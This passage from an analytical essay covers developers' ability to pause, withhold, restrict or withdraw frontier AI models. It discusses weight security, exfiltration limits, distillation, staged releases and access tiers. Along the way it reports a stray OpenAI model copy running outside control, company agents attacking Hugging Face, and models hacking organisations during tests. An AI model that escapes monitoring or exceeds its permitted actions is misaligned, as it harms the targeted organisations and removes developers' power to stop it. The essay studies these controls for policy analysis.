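OpenAI also continually checks for models running outside the system, which should help it find stray versions like the one it discovered on 29 July. When The Insider reported on the system, the rule in the fourth step applied only to research on the most advanced models, though OpenAI planned to extend it within days.

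Control Room is close to an ideal tool for refusing to run a model. It works because OpenAI owns or rents the hardware and controls the software on it. Someone who downloads a model's weights can run them with software that doesn't require permission.

### Shelving the release of GPT-6.1 Astra

During the September pause, OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a newer version of the model it had rated Critical. OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns, and the company said it had to weigh the model's abilities against its unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI reportedly kept the underlying base model for further training.

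OpenAI later described this as a delay. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, it said that it had wanted more time to meet its safety criteria, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra for professional use on 17 November, seven weeks after it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

Withholding a model from release does not stop its developer from running it. OpenAI could go on using GPT-6.1 Astra internally, and the July attack had come mainly from a model meant only for internal use. Anthropic told Axios in November that keeping a system inside the company does not eliminate the risks. But holding back a release does mean that only one company has the model. If OpenAI later decides that the model is too dangerous to run at all, it can still carry out that decision.

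Exame, summarising the Axios investigation, reports that some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their newest models were harder to control than earlier ones and might never be released. They were discussing whether to keep future models inside the companies or to stop training more advanced ones. Neither company had committed to either option.

### The order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

OpenAI chose its own pauses, but a government can also force a company to stop running a model that only it holds. The US Commerce Department did this in June with its order on Claude Fable 5. The model stayed offline for roughly 18 days, until Anthropic had dealt with the weakness in its safeguards.

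Anthropic would presumably have left Fable running without the order, so the government supplied the willingness to stop, which a sole holder may lack. The government knew which company to write to, and that company could comply within hours, so it needed no copy of the weights and no technical means of switching the model off. The order was much narrower than OpenAI's pauses. It restricted who could use a finished model because of a specific weakness, and it did not address whether Anthropic should train the next one.

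However, officials can give such an order only if they know about the danger. The government learned of the weakness in Fable after the model was public. The warnings at OpenAI in May and June came from internal tests, and the company's leaders did not understand them in time. A government that relied on OpenAI for information would probably have been no better able to act before the attack.

### Anthropic's pledge and its launches during the pause

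OpenAI's decisions applied only to OpenAI. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the second pause began. During the earlier pause, Anthropic had said that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a halt, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). It may well have believed this, but it had disclosed less than three weeks earlier that its own models had hacked three organisations during tests. A company deciding whether its own models are safe enough to keep training will tend to reach the conclusion that suits its plans.

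In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's willingness to refuse therefore depended on how far behind its competitors were, which is essentially Bostrom's worry about close races.

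*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as estimating that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a few months is not a significant lead, Anthropic's revised policy would seldom require it to pause.

Anthropic did slow down voluntarily later in the year. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was mainly to improve the protection of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if it was not satisfied by January. Smaller research projects continued, according to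 UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic had released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see the day training begins. The author still thinks the delay was real, because Anthropic had mentioned it in its stock market listing documents, where a false statement carries legal risk. Those documents are better evidence than an essay, but Anthropic still decides when the pause ends.

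Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build more capable ones. He recommends that the law require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days, roughly five times as long. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference to investors' pressure to release models quickly. The gap gives some idea of how much competition weakens a company's refusal even when no one else holds its model.

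OpenAI holds the only copy of its research model, so keeping the weights locked away indefinitely would be a binding refusal to run it. But OpenAI does not control equally capable models that others build. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) predicts that many outside models, including open ones, will soon match the abilities OpenAI's agents displayed in July. Someone with such a model could still make the same mistake or launch a similar attack on purpose.

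People who agree on this still disagree about what a careful company should do. Amodei (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026) argues that stopping AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Lifland (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026) thinks AI research and development should pause as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious about negotiating a joint slowdown. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without falling behind.

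Amodei and Lifland disagree largely about how much time safety research needs. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks very small, and Lifland reads him as expecting a slowdown within the United States to be nearly enough. Lifland thinks making superintelligent AI safe would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. If he is right, even a pause by every American company would end too early unless China joined it.

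## Anthropic's security standard and the theft of model weights

OpenAI locked away the weights of its research model in July 2026. This was effective because, as far as anyone knows, no outsider had a copy. If someone had already stolen the weights, the model could have kept running elsewhere without OpenAI knowing. A developer that wants to keep the power to refuse to run an unsafe model has to protect the weights from the day it trains the model, and for as long as the model remains dangerous.

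### Which attackers ASL-3 covers

Anthropic sorts its protections into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It first applied the third level, ASL-3, to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The standard has two parts, which cover misuse by customers and theft of the weights.

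Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a security standard that covers theft of model weights by hacktivists, criminal gangs, terrorist groups, corporate spies, ordinary employees, and state-sponsored hackers who use broad attacks on many targets. The standard excludes states that target Anthropic in particular, and about ten other groups that have similar resources and can devise new kinds of attack.

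Anthropic left these attackers out because it expected further testing to confirm that the model would not make them much more dangerous. This argument is reasonable for Opus 4 and weapons, since a state with its own weapons scientists probably needs less help than an amateur. It is weaker for a later model that can find software flaws or speed up AI research, because a state would want those abilities too. It also leaves out the effect on refusal, since a state that steals the weights becomes a second holder and may lose them to somebody else.

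The exclusion of insiders is more surprising. Anthropic had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. In the month it activated ASL-3, it amended a footnote to exclude all "sophisticated insiders," which the policy defines as people who have standing access to the systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic therefore doesn't claim that the standard would stop the employees best placed to steal the weights, although several of its measures would make theft harder for them.

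### RAND's five security levels

ASL-3 is Anthropic's own category, so it can't show how the company compares with other developers. The usual scale for that comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the research institute RAND. The study identifies 38 ways to attack a developer and estimates which kinds of attacker could carry out each one, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study. The study also defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers that a developer at each level could probably stop.

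| RAND level | Attackers | ASL-3 |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | In scope |
| SL2 | Professionals making broad or opportunistic attacks | In scope |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | In scope, except insiders with access to the weights |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Out of scope when they target Anthropic |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Out of scope |

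ASL-3 aims for security close to SL3 but has a gap in its protection against insiders. Those aims don't show whether Anthropic achieves them. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, points out that developers don't publicly state where they stand on RAND's scale.

The most useful recent evidence is an admission in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document, the company wrote that no leading AI developer, itself included, could currently protect its weights from sophisticated insiders and from states using new chains of software flaws. Anthropic has little reason to understate its own security, so its admission about itself is fairly convincing, but it knows less about its competitors' security.

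Anthropic's current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), does not promise to close this gap. It says the company will keep or improve its ASL-3 protections. It separately recommends security of roughly SL4 for any developer whose models could replace the rare experts needed to design new biological weapons, or could automate AI research. But Anthropic says it cannot commit to following such recommendations on its own, because competitors with weaker protections might overtake it.

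GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the pledge to pause that Anthropic dropped in February 2026. That pledge also applied to safeguards against theft, so poor security was a reason for Anthropic to stop. Anthropic may now continue despite poor security and report the risk.

### Limiting who can reach the weights

The simplest defence is to keep the weights in fewer places. According to *Security*, developers' staff sometimes kept them on research hardware and laptops, but the speaker expected developers to confine them increasingly to data centres. Anthropic's plans for ASL-3 included tools that let researchers work with a model without direct access to its weights. The company also restricts where cloud systems may store the weights, divides its network into separate parts, and lets only approved software run on employees' computers. It has also planned to set out fake weights, so that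 any attempt to take them reveals an intruder.

Somebody still has to be able to reach the real file. Under Anthropic's system of two-party control, an employee who needs access goes through four steps:

1. The employee proves their identity with a physical security key.
2. They give a reason for needing the weights.
3. A second person approves the request.
4. The permission expires automatically after a limited time.

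A criminal who steals one employee's password therefore can't use it to get the weights. Two employees working together, or an attacker who exploits a flaw in the software that enforces the rule, could still get them.

Encryption protects the weights in storage and in transit between machines, but a chip ordinarily has to decrypt them before computing with them. An administrator of the machine, or a hacker with the same access, might then be able to copy them from its memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The processor sets aside a protected area that even the administrator can't read, and sends the developer a cryptographic proof of which software is running there. The developer releases the decryption key only if that software is the approved version. This is particularly useful on rented hardware, but it doesn't help if the approved software has a flaw that leaks the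 weights, or if someone finds a way to break into the chip.

Anthropic said in 2025 that it had added more than 100 security controls for ASL-3 and that 5.2% of its employees worked on security or closely related tasks. The August 2026 report lists ten controls, including two-party approval and a requirement that staff with special cloud privileges log in again every hour. Anthropic removed caveats about six of the ten from the public version and didn't say which six. Publishing the caveats might help a thief, but without them outsiders can't judge how well the controls work.

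### How a limit on outgoing data buys time

The weights of a leading model are much larger than passwords or emails, which helps the defender. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems where it keeps the weights. Even an attacker who has got past every other defence needs a long transfer to get the file out, which gives the company time to notice and cut the connection.

A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, and dividing that by the connection's speed gives the transfer time.

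| Speed of outgoing data | Time to send one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 9.3 days |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days |

A thief could take the file overnight at the highest speed, but would need more than a week at 10 megabits a second, including several working days when someone might look at the traffic.

Attackers can shorten the transfer by storing each weight with less precision, which makes the model slightly worse but might halve the file and reduce the time from 9.3 days to 4.6. If they find ten separate routes out, each with its own limit of 10 megabits a second, they can copy the full terabyte in 22 hours. An employee with physical access might avoid the network by carrying the weights out on a drive.

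A developer also can't close the connection completely, because customers need the model's answers. A service sending out a million words a second, at six bytes a word, would send 48 megabits a second. A thief who disguised the weights as 1% of that traffic would need about 193 days to take them all, but the theft could be very hard to detect.

Extra time is useful only if the company acts on what it sees. OpenAI's staff noticed suspicious activity but let the test continue, and two weeks later the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. A nine-day transfer could also have finished before anyone stopped it. In 2025, Anthropic described its own limits as preliminary and hoped eventually to set them low enough that an attacker would have great difficulty removing the weights before the company detected the theft.

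Cutting the connection altogether would be more secure for models that have no outside customers, and Yudkowsky's 2017 plan called for it. Anthropic has been testing versions of this idea. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October, according to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, it had built prototypes of its main research systems under extreme security, mostly to measure how much such systems would slow its staff down. It planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

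### Copies the developer makes on purpose

Even a developer with good security has many copies of its own model, because each group of chips that answers customers' requests needs the full set of weights. As a hypothetical example, a company that served a model on 100,000 chips, with 16 chips per copy, would have 6,250 copies in use at once, plus backups. Any popular model will have far more copies than people or organizations holding them.

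Some model weights are on other companies' machines. According to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, OpenAI said in 2023 that it gave outsiders access to its most capable models over a network to keep the weights controlled, and named Microsoft as its technology partner. Anthropic requires partners that host its models to have security equivalent to its own, including logs of who did what, protection against insiders, and an approval process for putting a model on their systems.

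A cloud partner threatens a developer's ability to refuse to run a model much less than an anonymous downloader does. The developer knows who the partner is and has a contract with it, and a government can send both of them the same order. But every partner adds employees, buildings and software that a thief could exploit. The developer also has to trust the partner to find and stop every copy on its machines. OpenAI overlooked a version of its research model on systems it controlled, and finding that version on someone else's systems would presumably have been harder.

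Anthropic expects the problem to grow as developers add computing capacity from suppliers whose security varies. It is building its own data centres, and in October it added goals for their physical security. Building them may reduce its dependence on partners, but it also makes Anthropic responsible for guarding them.

Developers sometimes give model weights to outsiders, as Meta did with approved researchers before its first LLaMA model leaked in 2023. Once the weights are on recipients' own machines, the developer's limits on outgoing data no longer protect them.

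### Learning from a model's outputs

A rival can also acquire much of what a model can do without touching its weights. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, one. It works roughly as follows:

1. The rival sends the stronger model a large number of questions and tasks.
2. It records the answers and, if it can, the reasoning and the use of tools that led to them.
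3. It removes poor examples and trains its own model to produce the rest.

The new model has different weights and learns to imitate only what the examples show. If the examples are mostly about programming, it may gain little in biology. The rival also needs a reasonably capable model to start from and enough chips to train it. Developers routinely use this method to make cheaper versions of their own models, which is uncontroversial.

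The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model in secret. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so many of the accounts may have looked fairly ordinary. The same month, OpenAI told a US House committee that Chinese companies were hiding behind intermediaries to get around its restrictions, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*.

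The accusations broadened in September, when Anthropic named seven Chinese developers and attributed 151 million exchanges to an operation by Alibaba alone, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). Some of the developers allegedly passed their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, or bought transcripts from resellers. American government agencies accused six Chinese companies in an advisory on 8 September.

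China rejected the claims and threatened "countermeasures" if the United States used them to hold back Chinese developers, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Critics also call the American companies hypocritical, because they trained their own models on other people's writing without permission. Tom's Hardware mentions a report that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for one of its models.

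The charge of hypocrisy doesn't show that the accusations are false, but there are other reasons to treat them with caution. Most of the figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) notes that Anthropic has also consistently supported export restrictions on China. The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much a model improved. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that none of the disclosures measures how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI.

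Even modest gains from training on Claude's answers matter for the ability to refuse to run an unsafe system, because Anthropic has no control over a competitor's model trained this way. Shutting Claude down would cut off new examples but leave that model running. Anthropic also argues that such models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, though their developers could add their own. If those developers publish the weights, as many Chinese companies do, the abilities spread, in Anthropic's words, "beyond any single government's control."

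Anthropic tries to make its outputs less useful for training other models. It shows customers a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text, and with Claude Fable 5 it began using a smaller model to paraphrase the comments Claude makes between tool uses. To test these defences, the company trained models on transcripts of Claude's work. The defences clearly reduced what the models gained in programming and hacking, but the results in biology were mixed. Anthropic describes the protection as "not yet highly robust" against someone deliberately trying to get around it.

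A developer can fully prevent outsiders from distilling a model only by giving them no access to its outputs. This gives the developer another reason to keep a dangerous model off the market, even if it trusts its own security. Anthropic expects stealing Claude's weights to become more attractive as it closes the other routes to the model's abilities, so making distillation harder may encourage theft.

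Competitors can also learn from a developer's methods. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends RAND's scale to these methods and notes that someone can give away a valuable technique in a brief conversation. No limit on outgoing data would prevent that, and a rival who learned enough could build an equally dangerous model from scratch.

### Whether security can hold off a determined state

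Some security specialists think a company cannot keep model weights from a major government that is determined to get them. The company has to use the weights every day, on thousands of machines that many people maintain, while the government can spend years looking for one mistake or one employee to bribe or threaten. RAND's study largely supports them. It called robust protection against state attackers "currently not possible" and said that developers would need help from the national security community, according to *Responsible scaling policy v3*, a summary of Anthropic's explanation for its 2026 policy.

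Security below that standard can still be useful because it can keep out criminals and amateurs, who far outnumber governments. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation, that each holder independently has a 5% chance of running a dangerous model. If three governments steal a copy, the chance that at least one of them or the developer runs it is about 19%. With a hundred holders, it is 99.4%. Governments would also have some reason not to share a stolen model, but they have the data centres to run it on a large scale, and each may fear that another will use it first.

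Delaying a theft also helps, because models go out of date. If open-weight models catch up with the best closed ones in about six months, as Alexander estimates, a government that needs a year to steal a model may gain little that it couldn't have downloaded by then. The developer can use that year to improve its safeguards or warn others. And if each theft takes a government's best hackers years of work, that government can attempt fewer thefts.

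However, these benefits are greatest when the danger is temporary. If a model will still be dangerous in ten years, its developer has to prevent theft for all ten, since a single theft gives someone else a copy. With a 10% chance of theft each year, the chance that someone steals the weights is about 41% over five years and 65% over ten. The developer may also never learn of the theft, and could believe that switching the model off had ended its use while another holder was still running it.

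Anthropic's policy suggests that the level of security a developer needs depends on the strongest attackers who aren't subject to common safety rules. An agreement between governments could therefore make protecting the weights easier, provided they kept to it. A developer that is sure it will never need a model again could more simply erase the weights, leaving nothing to steal. But it would then be unable to study what went wrong with the model, and any copies already stolen would still exist.

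## Staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 and Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

A developer that has protected its weights still has to decide who may use the model, and a staged release splits that decision into steps. OpenAI released GPT-2 this way in 2019, publishing the weights of successively larger versions. Anthropic also released Claude Mythos Preview in stages in 2026, but it let selected organisations use the model over a network. Both companies could decline to take the next step, but only Anthropic could also withdraw access it had already given.

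### The four sizes of GPT-2

GPT-2 continues whatever text a user gives it. OpenAI trained four versions with different numbers of parameters, and the larger ones generally wrote more coherently. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the release, explains that the company published the smallest version first because it worried about fake news, impersonation and automated abuse on social media.

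| Month in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A paper on the model |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes, to help people build detectors |
| August | 774 million | The first version of its report |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report and the code of a better detector |

Between releases, OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums known for spreading disinformation or organising hate movements, looking for signs that people were misusing the versions already available. Its staff saw people discuss misusing GPT-2 but found no direct misuse. These people seemed to understand little about the technology, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues admit that this monitoring could easily miss a government or a skilled criminal group, so the findings mostly concern amateurs.

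OpenAI also recruited four outside research groups. It gave them the model under contract, a secure way to query it, or both. The contract barred them from passing the model on and required them to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it for publication.

Researchers at Cornell University tested whether GPT-2 could fool readers. People found hand-picked fake news stories credible about 66% of the time when they came from the 355-million-parameter version, and around 75% of the time when they came from the two larger versions, similar to real *New York Times* articles. A follow-up without hand-picking found less difference between the two largest versions than between the 355-million and 774-million ones. This was useful evidence for the November decision because it suggested that releasing the largest version would add less risk than the previous release had.

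Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, however, fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist writing and got text that stayed consistent with the ideology. OpenAI's best detector recognised the largest model's writing with about 95% accuracy, but an earlier detector's accuracy fell to 76% when OpenAI fine-tuned the model on Amazon reviews. OpenAI decided that the evidence as a whole justified publishing the largest version. If it had found serious misuse, it could have withheld that version, but it could not have recalled the three smaller versions it had already released.

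### The replication at Brown University

Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues trained their own 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 at Brown University, as *OpenGPT-2* describes, and put its weights online after OpenAI's August release but before its final one in November. Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI’s Strategy Questioned As Grad Students Recreate The Infamous GPT-2* puts the cost at about $50,000, the estimated value of the cloud computing. The students argued that large language models were the best available tool for countering machine-written text, so publishing one would help defenders.

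Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, had also intended to publish a replica, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. His decision did not affect whether the public got such a model. This is a small example of the problem that arises when many people hold a model, although here they had built their own copies instead of receiving them.

Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy would no longer work, because motivated people could reproduce the results whatever OpenAI decided. They had also found it hard to learn how far other groups had got, and a developer without that information doesn't know how much time its restraint gains.

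Training a model like GPT-2 has since become very cheap. In January 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, reported doing it for about $73, in three hours on a machine with eight GPUs, according to gu-log's *Karpathy Trained GPT-2 for Just $72* (2026). The estimate for the Brown replica was nearly 700 times higher. If GPT-2 had been dangerous, a few months' delay would have helped people prepare, but guarding OpenAI's copy could not have kept others from building similar models for long.

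### Restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the company was concerned the model would make large-scale cyberattacks more likely that year. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it.

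The first users were eleven partners, including Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They were to use the model for defensive work, such as searching their own code for flaws. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) sent and $125 per million received. They could reach the model through Anthropic or through cloud services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so most of them never needed the weights.

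Tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, supported this caution. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability since AISI began testing. AISI doesn't sell models, so its judgement is more convincing than Anthropic's. However, it tests models on simulated networks, which are easier to attack than well-defended real ones because nobody is monitoring them or responding to attacks.

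On 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including providers of power, water and healthcare. Each first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the original participants had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. It also says that a general release would need highly robust safeguards against misuse, which neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built.

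Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public a week later. Either its safeguards had improved very quickly, or the company had decided to accept weaker ones than it had just described. Three days after the release, the US government issued an order against Fable over a way to get around those safeguards.

Anthropic has continued to pair a public model with a less restricted twin. Claude Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September. According to *How to Use Claude Mythos*, a page on the personal website mythos.one, Fable 5.1 declines high-risk requests in cybersecurity and the life sciences or passes them to another Claude model. Only vetted organisations can use its twin, Claude Mythos 5.1. On 6 October Anthropic introduced three levels of access for security professionals, who apply for the one that suits their work. Members of Project Glasswing move to a level called Specialized Access.

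### Steps that a developer can reverse

OpenAI restricts the cyber features of GPT-6 Astra in a similar way. The version it began rolling out on 3 September refuses advanced cyber requests, but a small group of testers has access to the full features. OpenAI plans to widen this access through a programme called Daybreak, and it can also withdraw access from one tester or from everyone.

As the order against Fable showed, a developer can reverse even a public release of a hosted model. This stops further use of the model, but a partner that loses access to Mythos Preview still knows about the flaws the model found and keeps any attack code it wrote.

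Stability AI tried to combine the two approaches in 2022 with Stable Diffusion, a model that makes images. It first offered the model over a network and planned to publish the weights later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release. The leak ended the hosted stage before Stability AI chose to.

### Measuring how long others take to catch up

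Restricting a model keeps its abilities scarce only until others can offer an unrestricted equivalent. For downloadable models, researchers estimate this time with the open-weight lag. They find the earliest closed model that scored at least as well as a new open-weight model and count the time between the two releases. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was 3.4 months behind GPT-5.4. Claude Fable 5, the best closed model at the time, was further ahead. The lag measures how quickly open models caught up with earlier closed ones, so using it as a forecast assumes that they will keep the same pace.

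Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into a single index of general ability. It found that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind since January 2026. Its earlier estimate was three months.

AISI tested cyber ability in two ways. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore estimates a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It considers the second test weaker evidence because that test had fewer simulated networks than the first had short tasks. Neither test measured the lag in other dangerous fields, such as biology.

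Suppose a developer announces a model on 1 January and restricts it until 1 July. If *R* is the length of the restriction and *L* is the lag, the restriction keeps the ability out of general circulation for the smaller of *R* and *L*.

| Lag | Open-weight equivalent arrives | Time the restriction is effective | Time left on the restriction after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months (Epoch AI, general ability) | 1 May | 4 months | 2 months |
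| 4 months (AISI, cyber, low end) | 1 May | 4 months | 2 months |
| 7 months (AISI, cyber, high end) | 1 August | 6 months | None |

If open models lag by four months, the developer spends the last two months of the restriction refusing customers who could download an equivalent model. The whole restriction is useful if the lag is seven months, and the developer could then extend it by another month before an open model caught up.

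Mythos Preview seems to have kept its lead for longer than four months. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, just over four months after Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* places GLM-5.3's cyber ability level with that of the best closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier, which predate Mythos Preview. AISI had warned that its figures did not predict whether open models would soon repeat Mythos Preview's unusually large jump.

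The answer also depends on the skill. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% at finding and confirming flaws, slightly above Claude Mythos 5's 83.8%. On a test of turning flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. Restricting Mythos-level models might therefore no longer limit access to the first ability, but still limit access to the second.

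Closed competitors can catch up sooner than open-weight ones. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A closed rival matters less for the power to refuse than an open-weight one, because OpenAI can withdraw GPT-5.5 and a government can order it to. But a developer that holds a model back may lose customers to a closed rival long before an open-weight equivalent appears.

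### Tiers of access

Anthropic and OpenAI design their own levels of access and decide who qualifies. Toh and Jain would give the job of setting the rules to independent bodies such as national AI safety institutes. Toh and Jain propose three tiers:

1. Models for learning have limited abilities, and anyone may download them.
2. Models for research and business are more capable. Users may have to register and accept monitoring, and the requirements become stricter as the models improve.
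3. Models at or near the frontier are available only to vetted organisations with a suitable purpose. Nobody may publish their weights.

The assigning body would consider a model's abilities, autonomy, field of use, purpose and safety record, and would place the model in the highest tier that any of these indicates. A fairly modest system that can copy itself or acquire computing power would therefore belong in the third tier, even if its developer offered it as a teaching tool.

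The third tier would preserve the power to withdraw the most capable models, but only if every developer near the frontier has to follow the rules. If one country adopts the tiers and a company elsewhere publishes an equivalent model, people in the first country can download that instead. Given the measured lag, this could happen within months.

### A head start for defenders

Another proposal is to give defenders time to prepare before the weights become public. Z.ai did this voluntarily with GLM-5.3. It delayed the weights for two weeks and gave selected security partners access in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A researcher quoted in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* believed it was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety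 grounds. The delay resembled one step of the GPT-2 release because Z.ai could still change its mind before the two weeks ended.

A capable model can find many flaws in two weeks, but that is probably not enough time to repair them. Z.ai said its GLM models had already found over 2,400. Anthropic wrote in June that checking, reporting and fixing flaws had replaced finding them as the bottleneck in cybersecurity. Organisations then have to install the fixes. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports one critic's claim that ransomware gangs can change tactics in a week but a hospital can't.

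Security fixes can also help attackers. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had taken fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users, and turned them into working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. A head start is therefore most useful if it lasts until users have the fixed software, not just until the fix is written.

Some supporters of open source would make a defenders' period compulsory if open models caught up with closed ones. They compare it to the time security researchers give a company to fix a flaw before publishing the details. They would set its length in advance so that officials and competitors couldn't keep extending it. That gives developers certainty, but unless somebody can cancel the release, the weights come out on schedule even if defenders discover during the period that the model is far more dangerous than anyone thought.

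### Whether early access favours insiders

Early access to a powerful model is valuable, and the developer usually chooses who gets it. Many of the first Glasswing partners were among the world's largest technology companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also sold access to the model. Small security firms outside the group had to defend their customers against the same attackers with weaker tools. Researchers with early access may hesitate to publish criticism if the developer can take that access away.

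*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests letting a neutral third party or a release board choose the early users. Researchers would then have less reason to fear losing access over an unflattering result, and a developer would find it harder to favour its business partners. Anthropic has similarly suggested that an independent body might eventually take over large projects like Glasswing.

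The early group's work can also benefit people outside it. When Microsoft or the maintainers of Linux repair a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security organisations and lets open-source maintainers apply for access. These benefits are good evidence against the charge that Glasswing served only its members, though a security firm that competes with a member gains less from them.

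A neutral board would still have to exclude people, because admitting everyone would give attackers the same head start. The number of partners it could admit depends partly on what they receive. Solaiman and colleagues noted that adding partners raises the chance that a model is hacked or leaked early. If each partner held the weights and independently had a 1% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak would be about 39% with 50 partners and 87% with 200. Partners who only use the model over a network can share its outputs or lend someone an account, but they can't leak the weights. A developer that hosts the model can therefore admit a much larger early group.

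## LLaMA and WizardLM-2, withdrawn after they had been copied

If a developer gives early users a model's weights, any one of those users can end the staged release by sharing the file. Meta gave selected researchers the weights of its language model LLaMA in February 2023, and about a week later anyone could download them. In April 2024 a Microsoft team published WizardLM-2, realised that it had skipped a required safety test, and deleted the model within hours. Each company could stop distributing its model, but other people already had copies and kept sharing them.

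### The LLaMA leak

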